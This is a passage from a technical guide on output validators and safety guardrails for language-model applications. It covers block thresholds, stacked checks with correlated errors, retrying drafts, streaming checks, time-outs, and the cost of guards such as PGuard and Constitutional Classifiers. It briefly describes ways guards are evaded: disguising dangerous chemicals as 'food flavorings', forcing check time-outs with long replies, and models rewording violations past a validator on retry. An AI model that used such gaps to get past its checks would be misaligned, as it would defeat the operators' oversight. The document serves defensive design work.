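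People also disagree because the validator's errors affect them differently. An operator that faces bad publicity for a miss and no penalty for an unhelpful refusal will choose a low threshold, although its users might prefer a higher one. It may help to ask the policy's owner how many acceptable answers they would give up to stop one bad one. If they say *N*, the threshold is 1/(1 + *N*). A single policy can have several thresholds, since the owner might give up 200 acceptable answers to stop a wrong dose but only two to stop a rude remark.

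Blocking prevents less harm if users can get the same content another way. Suppose half of the people whose harmful answers the validator blocks get equivalent answers by rewording the question or switching to another chatbot. Blocking then prevents only half the harm a miss would cause, and the pharmacy's threshold doubles to about 1%. The operator can measure part of this effect by counting in its logs how often people reword a question after a block, but people who switch to another service are harder to count.

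The pharmacy is a good case for strictness because a parent may act on the answer within minutes without anyone checking it, a wrong answer may cause permanent injury, and a pharmacist can answer the same question by phone. If no pharmacist were available, a false block would leave a parent with a sick child and no advice, so the threshold for blocking should be higher.

A permissive validator suited GOV.UK Chat's closed pilot. In its July 2024 decision record, the Government Digital Service was more worried about false blocks than about bad answers getting through. Few people see a bad answer in a closed pilot, and the team can withdraw the service if something goes badly wrong. False blocks do more damage than usual, because a pilot is meant to show how the assistant answers and the team learns little about that from a blocked answer.

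The record contains no figure for how bad each kind of error would be and no target rate for either. The team left accuracy to be assessed later, which was reasonable with a deadline approaching, but nobody can now work out how much stricter the check should have become when the public began using the system. A team in that position could write down, even roughly, how much worse it considers one kind of error than the other, so that its successors know what to revise.

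### Three configurations of one guardrail

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) measured how different thresholds affect a whole application. Jev is a model that answers a developer's question, such as whether a text is harmful, with a probability. They placed it around Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and used 970 prompts. Of these, 520 came from AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests, and 450 came from XSTest, which pairs safe prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones that resemble them.

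In one configuration, the model worked alone. In another, Jev blocked every prompt with a harm score of at least 0.5. The tiered configuration blocked prompts that scored at least 0.9 and let through those below 0.3. For the prompts in between, the model wrote an answer and Jev checked it.

| Configuration | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused | Answers checked, as a share of all prompts |
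|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 73.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Check on the prompt | 2.4% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Tiered | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Check on the prompt, new threshold | 4.6% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Tiered, new thresholds | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

Whether the original prompt check is better than the original tiered version depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. The prompt check answers 3.2 percentage points fewer of the harmful prompts but refuses 6.8 points more of the safe ones. If 1% of prompts are harmful, the prompt check is better only if answering a harmful prompt is more than about 210 times as bad as refusing a safe one. If 10% are harmful, that threshold falls to about 19 times.

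Most of the tiered version's advantage on refusals came from the choice of thresholds. With its threshold raised to 0.765, the simple prompt check had the same 4.0% refusal rate as the original tiered version and led to fewer answers to harmful prompts. The tiered version regained a small lead when its own thresholds were retuned. Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose these new thresholds on the same 970 prompts they used to measure the results, so both retuned rows are probably optimistic.

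To test this, they chose thresholds using 60% of the prompts, allowing at most 10% of safe prompts to be refused, and applied those thresholds to the rest. There, 14% of the safe prompts were refused, and the tiered version that did best on the first part didn't check any answers. The second part had only about 100 safe prompts, so much of the overshoot could be due to chance. A developer with a firm limit on refusals should aim below it.

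Checking answers did little in this study. In the original tiered version, Jev reviewed 79 answers and blocked 13, of which seven were replies to harmful prompts and six to safe ones. One of the researchers read all 13 and found harmful content only in the seven. Jev blocked 19% of the answers it reviewed to harmful prompts and 14% of those to safe prompts, so in this middle range it barely distinguished between the two. This may be partly because it read each answer without the question. For example, a reply about how to choke an opponent in judo scored 0.80 and was blocked.

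Checking answers did let through some good ones that the simple check would have blocked. "What is suicide?" scored 0.59 as a prompt, enough for the simple check to block it, but the answer scored 0.03 and went through. Some of the harmful prompts in the table may also have received harmless replies. When the model worked alone, six of a sample of 40 answers to harmful prompts contained nothing harmful.

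### Judging the answer instead of the request

Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, built a guard called OutGuard to avoid blocking requests that the model would have refused or answered safely by itself. It uses the model's activations, as some of Karne's monitors did, to predict whether the answer will be harmful. OutGuard has a small classifier for each selected layer of the model and uses the majority prediction. In training, Li and Zhan counted a harmful request as safe if the model had refused it or replied with a caution.

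OutGuard was tested on two models that accept images as well as text. On test data similar to its training data, it missed 5.5% of harmful cases and wrongly refused 7.5% of safe ones with one model. With the other, it missed 1.2% and wrongly refused 6.3%.

The training labels seem to matter more than OutGuard's design. Li and Zhan took LoD, an existing guard that judges requests, and retrained its classifier on their own data with labels based on the answers. Its wrongful refusals fell from 63% to 11% with the first model and from 64% to 13% with the second. Its misses rose from 0.3% to 9.5% with the first model and hardly changed with the second. A developer who already has a guard could try relabelling its training data before replacing it.

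OutGuard still wrongly blocked a lot of unfamiliar safe material. It refused 21% and 26% of safe cases in datasets it had not trained on. Li and Zhan added generated images to the safe prompts from XSTest, which are innocent questions that sound dangerous. OutGuard refused 58% and 63% of these, and the other guards refused between 71% and 100%.

### Combining validators

Developers often run several validators and block an answer if it fails any of them. False blocks then add up across validators, as they do across the rules of a long policy. Five independent checks that each wrongly block 2% of acceptable answers will together block 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, of them.

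Checking an answer repeatedly as it grows has a similar effect. Na's own guard can score the answer again after every sentence and stop it once the score crosses the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 95% of harmful answers, but also 28.5% of harmless ones, since a harmless answer had to pass every check.

The benefit of adding validators depends on whether they miss the same answers. If two checks each miss a share *m* of violations and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is

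*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

With *m* = 20%, this is 4% if the errors are independent and 12% if the correlation is 0.5. The table shows what happens if each check also wrongly blocks 2% of acceptable answers, with the same correlation between those errors.

| Arrangement | Correlation | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | – | 20% | 2% |
| Block if either objects | 0 | 4% | 4.0% |
| Block if either objects | 0.5 | 12% | 3.0% |
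| Block only if both object | 0 | 36% | 0.04% |
| Block only if both object | 0.5 | 28% | 1.0% |

A correlation of 0.5 between the mistakes of strong language models is realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better and compared their mistakes. The average correlation was 0.21 among ten judges built from small open models, and 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged whether one sentence followed from another.

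Both studies convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges. For *n* judges it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Kohli's nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and Hossain and colleagues' ten are equivalent to 3.5. As *n* grows, the equivalent number approaches 1/*ρ*, so at Kohli's correlation, no number of similar judges would be equivalent to more than 2.6 independent ones. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. An operator that blocks only on a unanimous vote should therefore expect some mistaken blocks.

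Choosing models from different developers may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors between models from the same developer and between models that were individually accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that error correlation was almost the same for frontier models from one company (0.40) as for those from different companies (0.42). The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was much lower, at 0.07. At that level, two checks that each miss 20% would jointly miss about 5%. But the small models chose the right answer only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing, so a validator built on one might wrongly block many outputs.

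These studies measured mistakes in comparing answers or sentences, so two validators may miss the same violations more or less often than the studies suggest. A developer can measure the correlation by running both checks on the same labelled violations. A fair test then compares the pair with the better check alone, with that check's threshold lowered until both options produce the same total number of false blocks. In this comparison, combining Karne's monitors rarely beat using the better one alone.

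### Choosing what happens after a failed check

The threshold rule covers only two actions, passing an answer or blocking it. A milder action does less harm when the validator flags a correct answer, so it is worth taking at a lower probability of error. Suppose the pharmacy can show an answer with a warning to confirm the dose with a pharmacist. The warning prevents half the harm from wrong doses, and putting it on a correct answer costs 20p in wasted time and worry. The cheapest policy is then to pass answers whose probability of being wrong is below 0.05%, add the warning between 0.05% and 0.94%, and block above 0.94%, which is nearly double the blocking threshold without the warning.

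Sending doubtful answers to a reviewer works the same way. Lan and colleagues used illustrative penalties of 1 for a false block, 100 for a miss and 0.5 for a review. If the reviewer never errs, the best policy would be to pass an answer when the probability that it is bad is below 0.5%, review it between 0.5% and 50%, and block it above 50%.

The reviewer tested was GPT-5.5, with its threshold set to avoid misses. On the calibration data, it caught every harmful input but wrongly blocked 98.6% of harmless ones. With a penalty of 0.5 per review, using this reviewer is always worse than blocking the input outright, because it lets through only 1.4% of harmless inputs. In the main test, every combination of detector and reviewer had to send more than 91% of inputs for review to reduce misses to 1%, and still wrongly blocked 41% to 46% of harmless inputs. A human reviewer would probably judge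 inputs more accurately, but couldn't read that many.

When the application blocks an answer, it has to tell the user something. Naming the failed rule would help an honest user ask a better question, but it would also help an attacker learn what to avoid. GOV.UK Chat's 2024 message did not name the rule, and the Government Digital Service acknowledged in its record that the message would not at first meet the design standard of the rest of the service. The message also affects how much a false block harms the user, since someone who learns where else to look loses less than someone who reads only that the assistant can't help.

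### Regenerating until something passes

If the application regenerates failed drafts, a false block causes a short delay instead of a refusal, but every new draft is another chance for a bad answer to get through.

Suppose that for some kind of request 60% of drafts are bad, and the validator misses 20% of bad drafts and blocks 3% of good ones. On one attempt, a bad answer reaches the user with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%, and a good one with probability 0.4 × 0.97 = 38.8%. The other 49.2% of drafts fail. If the application keeps trying until something passes, the share of requests that end in a bad answer is

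0.12 / (0.12 + 0.388) ≈ 24%.

| Maximum attempts | Bad answer | Good answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 39% | 49% |
| 2 | 18% | 58% | 24% |
| 3 | 21% | 67% | 12% |
| No limit | 24% | 76% | 0% |

Retrying adds about 3.2 good answers for each bad one it lets through, so it is worthwhile only if a bad answer does less than 3.2 times as much harm as no answer. If a bad answer does more harm than that, the operator shouldn't release the first draft either, because 24% of the drafts that pass are bad. It would do better to recognise such requests and decline them.

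In practice an operator may not know which requests are this difficult, and then answers that pass on later attempts are more likely to be bad than those that pass on the first. Suppose a tenth of requests are this difficult and the rest produce bad drafts 2% of the time. Of the answers that pass on the first attempt, 1.7% are bad. Most easy requests pass on the first attempt, so more than half of the retries are for difficult ones, and the share of passing answers that are bad rises to 9.5% on the second attempt and 21% on the third.

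Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this pattern in programming tasks. They had models write up to 200 solutions per task, accepted the first that passed a basic set of tests, and checked whether it was correct with a much larger set. The share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the easy tasks passed early and the hard ones remained. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the value of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with free computing. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero attempts.

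The models in that experiment are now old, and better ones write fewer bad drafts. But the limit comes from the checker, because more attempts don't help it detect the kinds of error it misses. For example, *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) tests whether AI agents can restore old software, and one of its criteria required a solution to pass 90% of cases. With 13 cases, 12 were enough for full marks, so a circuit design with a proven fault passed. An application that retries against a checker with a gap like this will keep going until it finds either a correct answer or a wrong one that the checker misses.

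Retries are safer if the new request includes the rule that the first draft failed. If this cuts the share of bad drafts on the second attempt from 60% to 20%, only about 5% of the second drafts that pass would be bad. But the feedback could also lead the model to reword a violation so that the validator no longer detects it, which would raise the miss rate on second drafts. The developer should therefore label a sample of second drafts separately from first drafts, and use a stricter threshold for second drafts if they turn out worse.

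## The time and money each check costs

A check uses computing time, can make the user wait and adds to the bill, and a design that reduces one of these can increase another. The delay before the first word appears is usually the one that matters most. A check that runs while the user is already reading adds no delay, but it needs as much computing as one that holds the answer back. The price depends on what the provider charges for, such as the amount of text or the number of requests.

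### Where the delay comes from

Suppose a model starts writing 0.5 seconds after the question arrives and takes ten seconds to write a 500-token answer. With streaming, which shows the text as the model writes it, the user starts reading at 0.5 seconds. If a validator needs the whole answer and takes one second to check it, nothing appears until 11.5 seconds, which is 11 seconds later. Ten of those seconds are spent waiting for the model to finish writing and only one on the check, so a validator twice as fast would save just half a second.

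The application can instead check the answer in pieces and release each piece that passes. If the model starts at time *s* and writes *v* tokens a second, and each check covers *k* tokens and takes *c* seconds, the first words appear at

*s* + *k*/*v* + *c*.

With 100-token pieces and 0.2 seconds per check, the first piece appears after 0.5 + 2 + 0.2 = 2.7 seconds. The model keeps generating text while the validator runs, so later checks add little delay.

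| Design | First word visible | Checks per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stream without checking | 0.5 s | 0 |
| Check the whole answer, then show it | 11.5 s | 1 |
| Check 100-token pieces | 2.7 s | 5 |
| Check 20-token pieces | 1.1 s | 25 |
| Show at once, check 100-token pieces in the background | 0.5 s | 5 |

Checking a response in smaller pieces lets text appear sooner but requires more checks. If each check also rereads the earlier text for context, checking a 500-token response in five equal pieces requires reading 1,500 tokens in total, and checking it in 25 pieces requires reading 6,500. A single check at the end reads only 500. Software that saves the results of processing earlier text can avoid most of this repetition.

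Checking an answer in pieces also means judging the beginning before the rest exists. Suppose the pharmacy's rule is that any answer recommending a dose must state the daily maximum. An answer that gives the dose in its first sentence and the maximum in its last follows the rule, but the first piece alone violates it. Two pieces can also look harmless separately but break a rule together.

A fast filter may add much less delay than waiting for the complete answer instead of streaming it. Microsoft estimates that its guardrails add about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they run, so checking both the question and the answer would add about 100 to 200 milliseconds, not counting any wait for the complete answer.

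### GOV.UK Chat's single call

GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer a question, but that figure covers the whole process, so it doesn't show how much time the output check adds. The Government Digital Service attributes the slowness to the latest models, which were more powerful than earlier versions but slower to respond. It put accuracy first and found that users accepted the wait, although they were more satisfied when the team simulated faster answers.

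The 2024 decision to put all the rules into one call had already saved some time and money. Suppose there are ten rules of 100 tokens each and the draft has 500 tokens. One combined call reads 1,500 tokens. Ten separate calls read 6,000, because each has to include the draft. The calls can run at the same time, but the application has to wait for the slowest. If each has a 5% chance of taking more than two seconds, the chance that at least one of them does is

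1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Providers limit the number of requests and tokens they accept per minute. Separate calls also use up the request limit ten times as fast and the token limit four times as fast.

The Government Digital Service reported good accuracy from its tests of the combined call, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also considered training a model for the task, which might have been more accurate but would have required a large set of examples and retraining when the rules changed. The team did only preliminary work on this option, so its record has no measured comparison. A team without a deadline could test the combined call and separate questions on the same drafts, since separate questions improved the results of small guard models in *SafePyramid*.

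Streaming did well in the pilots' user research, which included a study of 144 people who tried four answer speeds and three ways of displaying a response. The Government Digital Service is considering it but expects substantial work because some guardrails need redesigning. The existing output check needs a finished draft, but streaming shows the first words before the draft is finished. The team would have to check incomplete text or show unchecked text, and decide what to do if text fails a check after the user has read it.

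### Streaming with a check

The *Streaming vs Blocking* page of OpenAI's guardrails documentation describes checking the whole answer before showing it as the safe default, and streaming as faster but less safe. Some validators, such as AWS's Automated Reasoning checks, require the first approach because they accept only complete responses. Holding the answer back also lets the application replace a failed draft without the user noticing. In the example above, one replacement would double the wait to 23 seconds.

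Amazon and Microsoft both check streamed answers in pieces by default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* calls this synchronous mode, in which the guardrail holds back one or more pieces, scans them, and then releases them. The default interval between checks is 50 characters, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). At about four characters per English token, a 500-token answer would need around 40 checks, or two if the developer raised the interval to 1,000 characters.

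If a later piece fails its check, the user is left with only the beginning of an answer, which can be worse than no answer when the missing part contains a condition or a warning. Repeated checks also stop harmless answers more often, as they did with Na's guard.

Both companies also let developers show text immediately and check it in the background. In AWS's asynchronous mode, the guardrail blocks any further pieces once it finds a problem, but the user may already have received inappropriate text. This mode can't mask sensitive information.

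Microsoft's *Content streaming* says its Asynchronous Filter guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the violating text. That is about 250 tokens, or five seconds of output in the example. In one of the documentation's samples, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The words go out as the model produces them, until the filter reports a copyright match in a stretch of nearly 1,000 characters and ends the stream.

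The filter stops the stream but leaves the text already shown on the user's screen, so the developer has to write code that removes the text or explains what was wrong with it. Text that the filter flags late as protected material may also fall outside Microsoft's commitment to protect customers against copyright claims. When Microsoft (2023) announced the feature, only approved customers could use it. Developers can now turn it on themselves. Microsoft suggests it for internal programming tools and creative writing, and recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

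Retraction works better for some violations than for others. A user who sees a wrong opening time replaced by the right one has probably lost nothing. If the assistant has shown another customer's address, removing it five seconds later does not undo the disclosure. Applications that read answers aloud can't retract what the user has already heard.

When a filter blocks a streamed answer, Microsoft still charges for the prompt and for the tokens generated before the stream stopped. AWS charges for every Automated Reasoning request, whatever the result, and suggests storing results for identical or similar queries. An Automated Reasoning check takes longer when the policy has more variables, so removing unused ones may speed it up.

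### Scoring text as the model writes it

Training a guard to judge unfinished text is difficult because the labels usually describe complete conversations. If two answers share a harmless first half and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions, ordinary training pulls the harm score for that shared half towards 50%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how they reduced this problem at Anthropic. They trained a probe on the protected model's activations. During training, they average its raw score over 16 tokens so that one unusual word does not stop an answer. With *z*ₜ for the averaged score at token *t*, they weight the error at that token in proportion to

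exp(*z*ₜ/*τ*),

where the constant *τ* controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. If the probe scores the harmless first half low, those tokens get almost no weight, so a later violation does not push their scores up. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer gets a large weight, which suits streaming because a single flag stops everything that follows.

*PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, handles the problem with more detailed labels, which mark whether individual segments of a conversation are unsafe. It also reads activations from the model that writes the answer. It combines readings from several layers at each token and scores the text for 29 kinds of harm. Some versions also keep a running summary of the earlier text.

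This adds very little delay. In tests on three models with 9 billion to 122 billion parameters, PGuard increased the time to the first token by at most 3.56% and the time for each later token by at most 3.07%. In the example above, the first word would appear at about 0.52 seconds instead of 0.5, and the answer would finish about 0.3 seconds later. Running a separate large guard model raised the total serving cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the unprotected model, while one version of PGuard raised it to 1.036 times on text.

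Of the unsafe answers that PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of their tokens and 92.3% within the first fifth. A tenth of the 500-token answer takes one second to generate. These percentages count from the start of the answer, not from the point where it becomes harmful, so a guard that mostly reacted to the prompt, as the first HaloGuard did, could get a similar result. A better test of streaming would include answers that turn harmful halfway through and measure how much harmful text gets out before the flag.

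PGuard's false blocks are harder to accept than its delay. The table compares one of its most accurate versions for text answers with three separate guard models. Alpaca contains simple instructions, WildChat contains real chatbot conversations, and the last column shows the average of two tests of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Guard | F1 on answers | Alpaca answers blocked | WildChat answers blocked | Answers to alarming prompts blocked |
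|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGuard on Qwen3.5-9B | 86.0% | 0.24% | 4.69% | 4.43% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.1% | 0.15% | 4.16% | 0.98% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 83.0% | 0.12% | 1.94% | 0.45% |
| WildGuard-7B | 81.6% | 0.35% | 1.43% | 0.31% |

PGuard blocked almost 20 times as many WildChat answers as Alpaca answers, so a developer who tested it only on simple instructions would badly underestimate how often it blocks ordinary answers. At the WildChat rate, it would block about one in 21. That is too many for most chatbots, but it may be tolerable if flagged answers go to a second check instead of being blocked.

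### Avoiding written-out reasoning

A guard that writes out its reasoning is slow because it generates the text one token at a time. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, measured how much time a guard can save by skipping this step. They started with ARBITER, a guard that writes an argument for treating a prompt as safe, another for treating it as unsafe, and a comparison of the two. They then trained a second guard, LR-Guard, to reproduce the results without writing the text. LR-Guard adds 32 learned placeholder tokens to the prompt and processes them in a single pass before giving its verdict.

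The table shows times on an Nvidia H100 processor. The full output includes the verdict and the words that made the prompt unsafe.

| Guard and output | One prompt at a time | Average per prompt, batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| ARBITER, full output | 9.82 s | 0.66 s |
| LR-Guard, full output | 0.51 s | 0.06 s |
| LR-Guard, verdict alone | 0.07 s | 0.02 s |
| LR-Guard, full output and reconstructed reasoning | 2.80 s | 0.15 s |

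The last column measures processor time per prompt, not how long a user waits, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean a fast check. At 0.06 seconds per prompt, LR-Guard takes about three seconds to process a batch of 50. Compared with handling prompts one at a time, batching cuts the processor time per prompt by a factor of eight but makes each user wait about six times as long.

The saving did little harm to accuracy. When both guards were trained and tested on WildGuardMix, LR-Guard had an F1 of 88.9% and ARBITER 89.1%. LR-Guard did better in six of the nine combinations of training and test data. LR-Guard can explain a verdict on request, but it writes the explanation after the verdict and learned to do so by imitating ARBITER's text, so the explanation isn't a reliable record of how LR-Guard decided.

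Both guards check prompts, not answers, so the times may not carry over exactly. If they did, a whole-answer check would delay the 500-token answer to 20.3 seconds with ARBITER and 11.0 seconds with LR-Guard. A prompt check can also run while the model is drafting. Even ARBITER would usually finish in under ten seconds, before the draft was complete, so it would add no delay if the application was already holding back the answer. The operator would still pay for the check's computing, and for drafts that the application discards when the prompt fails.

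### Checking only suspicious answers

An application can save money by running a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what the first check flags, much as the tiered Jev guardrail reviewed only some answers. If the first stage costs *c*₁ per answer, the second costs *c*₂, and the first forwards a share *q* of the traffic, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *qc*₂.

If the first stage costs £100 per million answers, the second costs £2,000 per million, and the first forwards 5% of answers to the second, the total is £100 + 0.05 × £2,000 = £200 per million. That is a tenth of the cost of running the second stage on every answer.

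The expensive second stage can only catch violations that the first stage flags. If the first stage flags 95% of violations and the second catches 90% of those, overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. With 1,000 violations in a million answers, the two stages stop 855. If the second stage ran on every answer and still caught 90% of violations, it would stop 900.

Two stages also make fewer false blocks, because an answer is blocked only if both stages flag it. The first stage here forwards 49,050 acceptable answers. If the second wrongly blocks 1% of them, about 490 users lose an acceptable answer, compared with 9,990 if the second stage checked every answer with the same error rate. At the pharmacy's prices of £800 per miss and £4 per false block, the 45 extra misses cost £36,000 and the avoided false blocks save about £38,000. Both amounts are far larger than the £1,800 saved on computing.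 The 1% is probably optimistic, because the answers the first stage forwards are likely to be difficult. The pharmacy should therefore choose between the designs mainly by measuring their errors.

*PGuard* tested YuFeng-XGuard as a second check on the answers PGuard flagged. PGuard flagged only 0.215% of Alpaca answers, so the second model had few to review, and its review reduced the share blocked to 0.056%. On answers to jailbreak prompts, the second check raised precision from 95% to 100%, but recall stayed at 86.4% because it couldn't catch unsafe answers that PGuard had missed. These percentages would fit a test with only 22 unsafe answers, of which PGuard found 19, in which case the recall figure is a rough estimate.

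Anthropic's experience shows how much computing a less demanding first stage can save. Its Constitutional Classifiers block attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the successor's added computing at about 1% and its refusal rate at 0.05%.

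Cunningham and colleagues also tested the designs in between:

| Design | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading both sides of the conversation | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

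Reading both sides of the exchange raised the cost by half, but it made the system harder to fool with tricks such as having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". In the third design, a small classifier that cost about a third as much as the large one checked all the traffic and forwarded roughly 10% of it to the large one. With the large classifier's cost set to 1, the formula gives a total of 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report, so making the second stage cheaper could have saved less than a quarter of the total.

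They replaced the first stage with a probe, which reuses activations the protected model has already computed. In their example, a probe needs about 20,000 times fewer calculations per token than a small guard model, so the first term almost disappears. With 5.5% of traffic forwarded, the cost falls to about 0.055, an eighth of 0.43. Staging explains only part of the reduction in the table, because a newer large classifier and faster software had already cut costs by a factor of three.

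The improvement in refusals is less clear. In the table, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% of traffic for the comparable version of the older design to 0.05% for the final design. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, which is measured from 0.38%. The final design also refused slightly more than the two before it, and these rates may include some correct refusals. The final jailbreak rate comes from a single discovery in about 198,000 attempts. The true rate could be as high as 28 per million, so the final gain in security is much less well established than the saving in computing.

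### When a check does not finish in time

When a validator crashes or takes too long, the application has to either release an unchecked answer or withhold it. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says that if its filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The response carries the usual success code, and an error entry in the filter results shows that no check took place. An application that ignores this entry will treat the unchecked answer as one that passed.

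API7 makes software that routes requests between applications and AI services. Its documentation gives an example of the stricter choice, in which the software waits up to two seconds for AWS's guardrail and blocks the request if no decision arrives.

The threshold rule also applies to answers whose checks time out. If time-outs happen at random, the probability that an unchecked answer is wrong equals the base rate. The pharmacy should block answers that are more than 0.5% likely to be wrong, so it should release unchecked answers if the base rate is 0.1% and withhold them if it is 2%.

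Time-outs are often not random, however, because long answers take longer to check and contain more claims that could be wrong. An attacker may also be able to cause a time-out, for instance by asking for a very long reply. The developer can label a sample of timed-out answers to see how often they violate the rule, and should withhold all timed-out answers if the validator is there to stop deliberate misuse. An hour-long failure of the validator would then stop the whole assistant for that hour. A simpler backup check, or a referral to the pharmacist, would keep some of the service running.

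A longer time limit for checks leaves fewer answers unchecked but makes some users wait longer. Suppose 1% of checks take more than two seconds and 0.1% take more than five. Raising the limit from two seconds to five cuts the number of unchecked answers by 90% and makes one user in 100 wait up to three seconds longer. The longer limit is probably worth it for an assistant that already takes ten seconds to reply.
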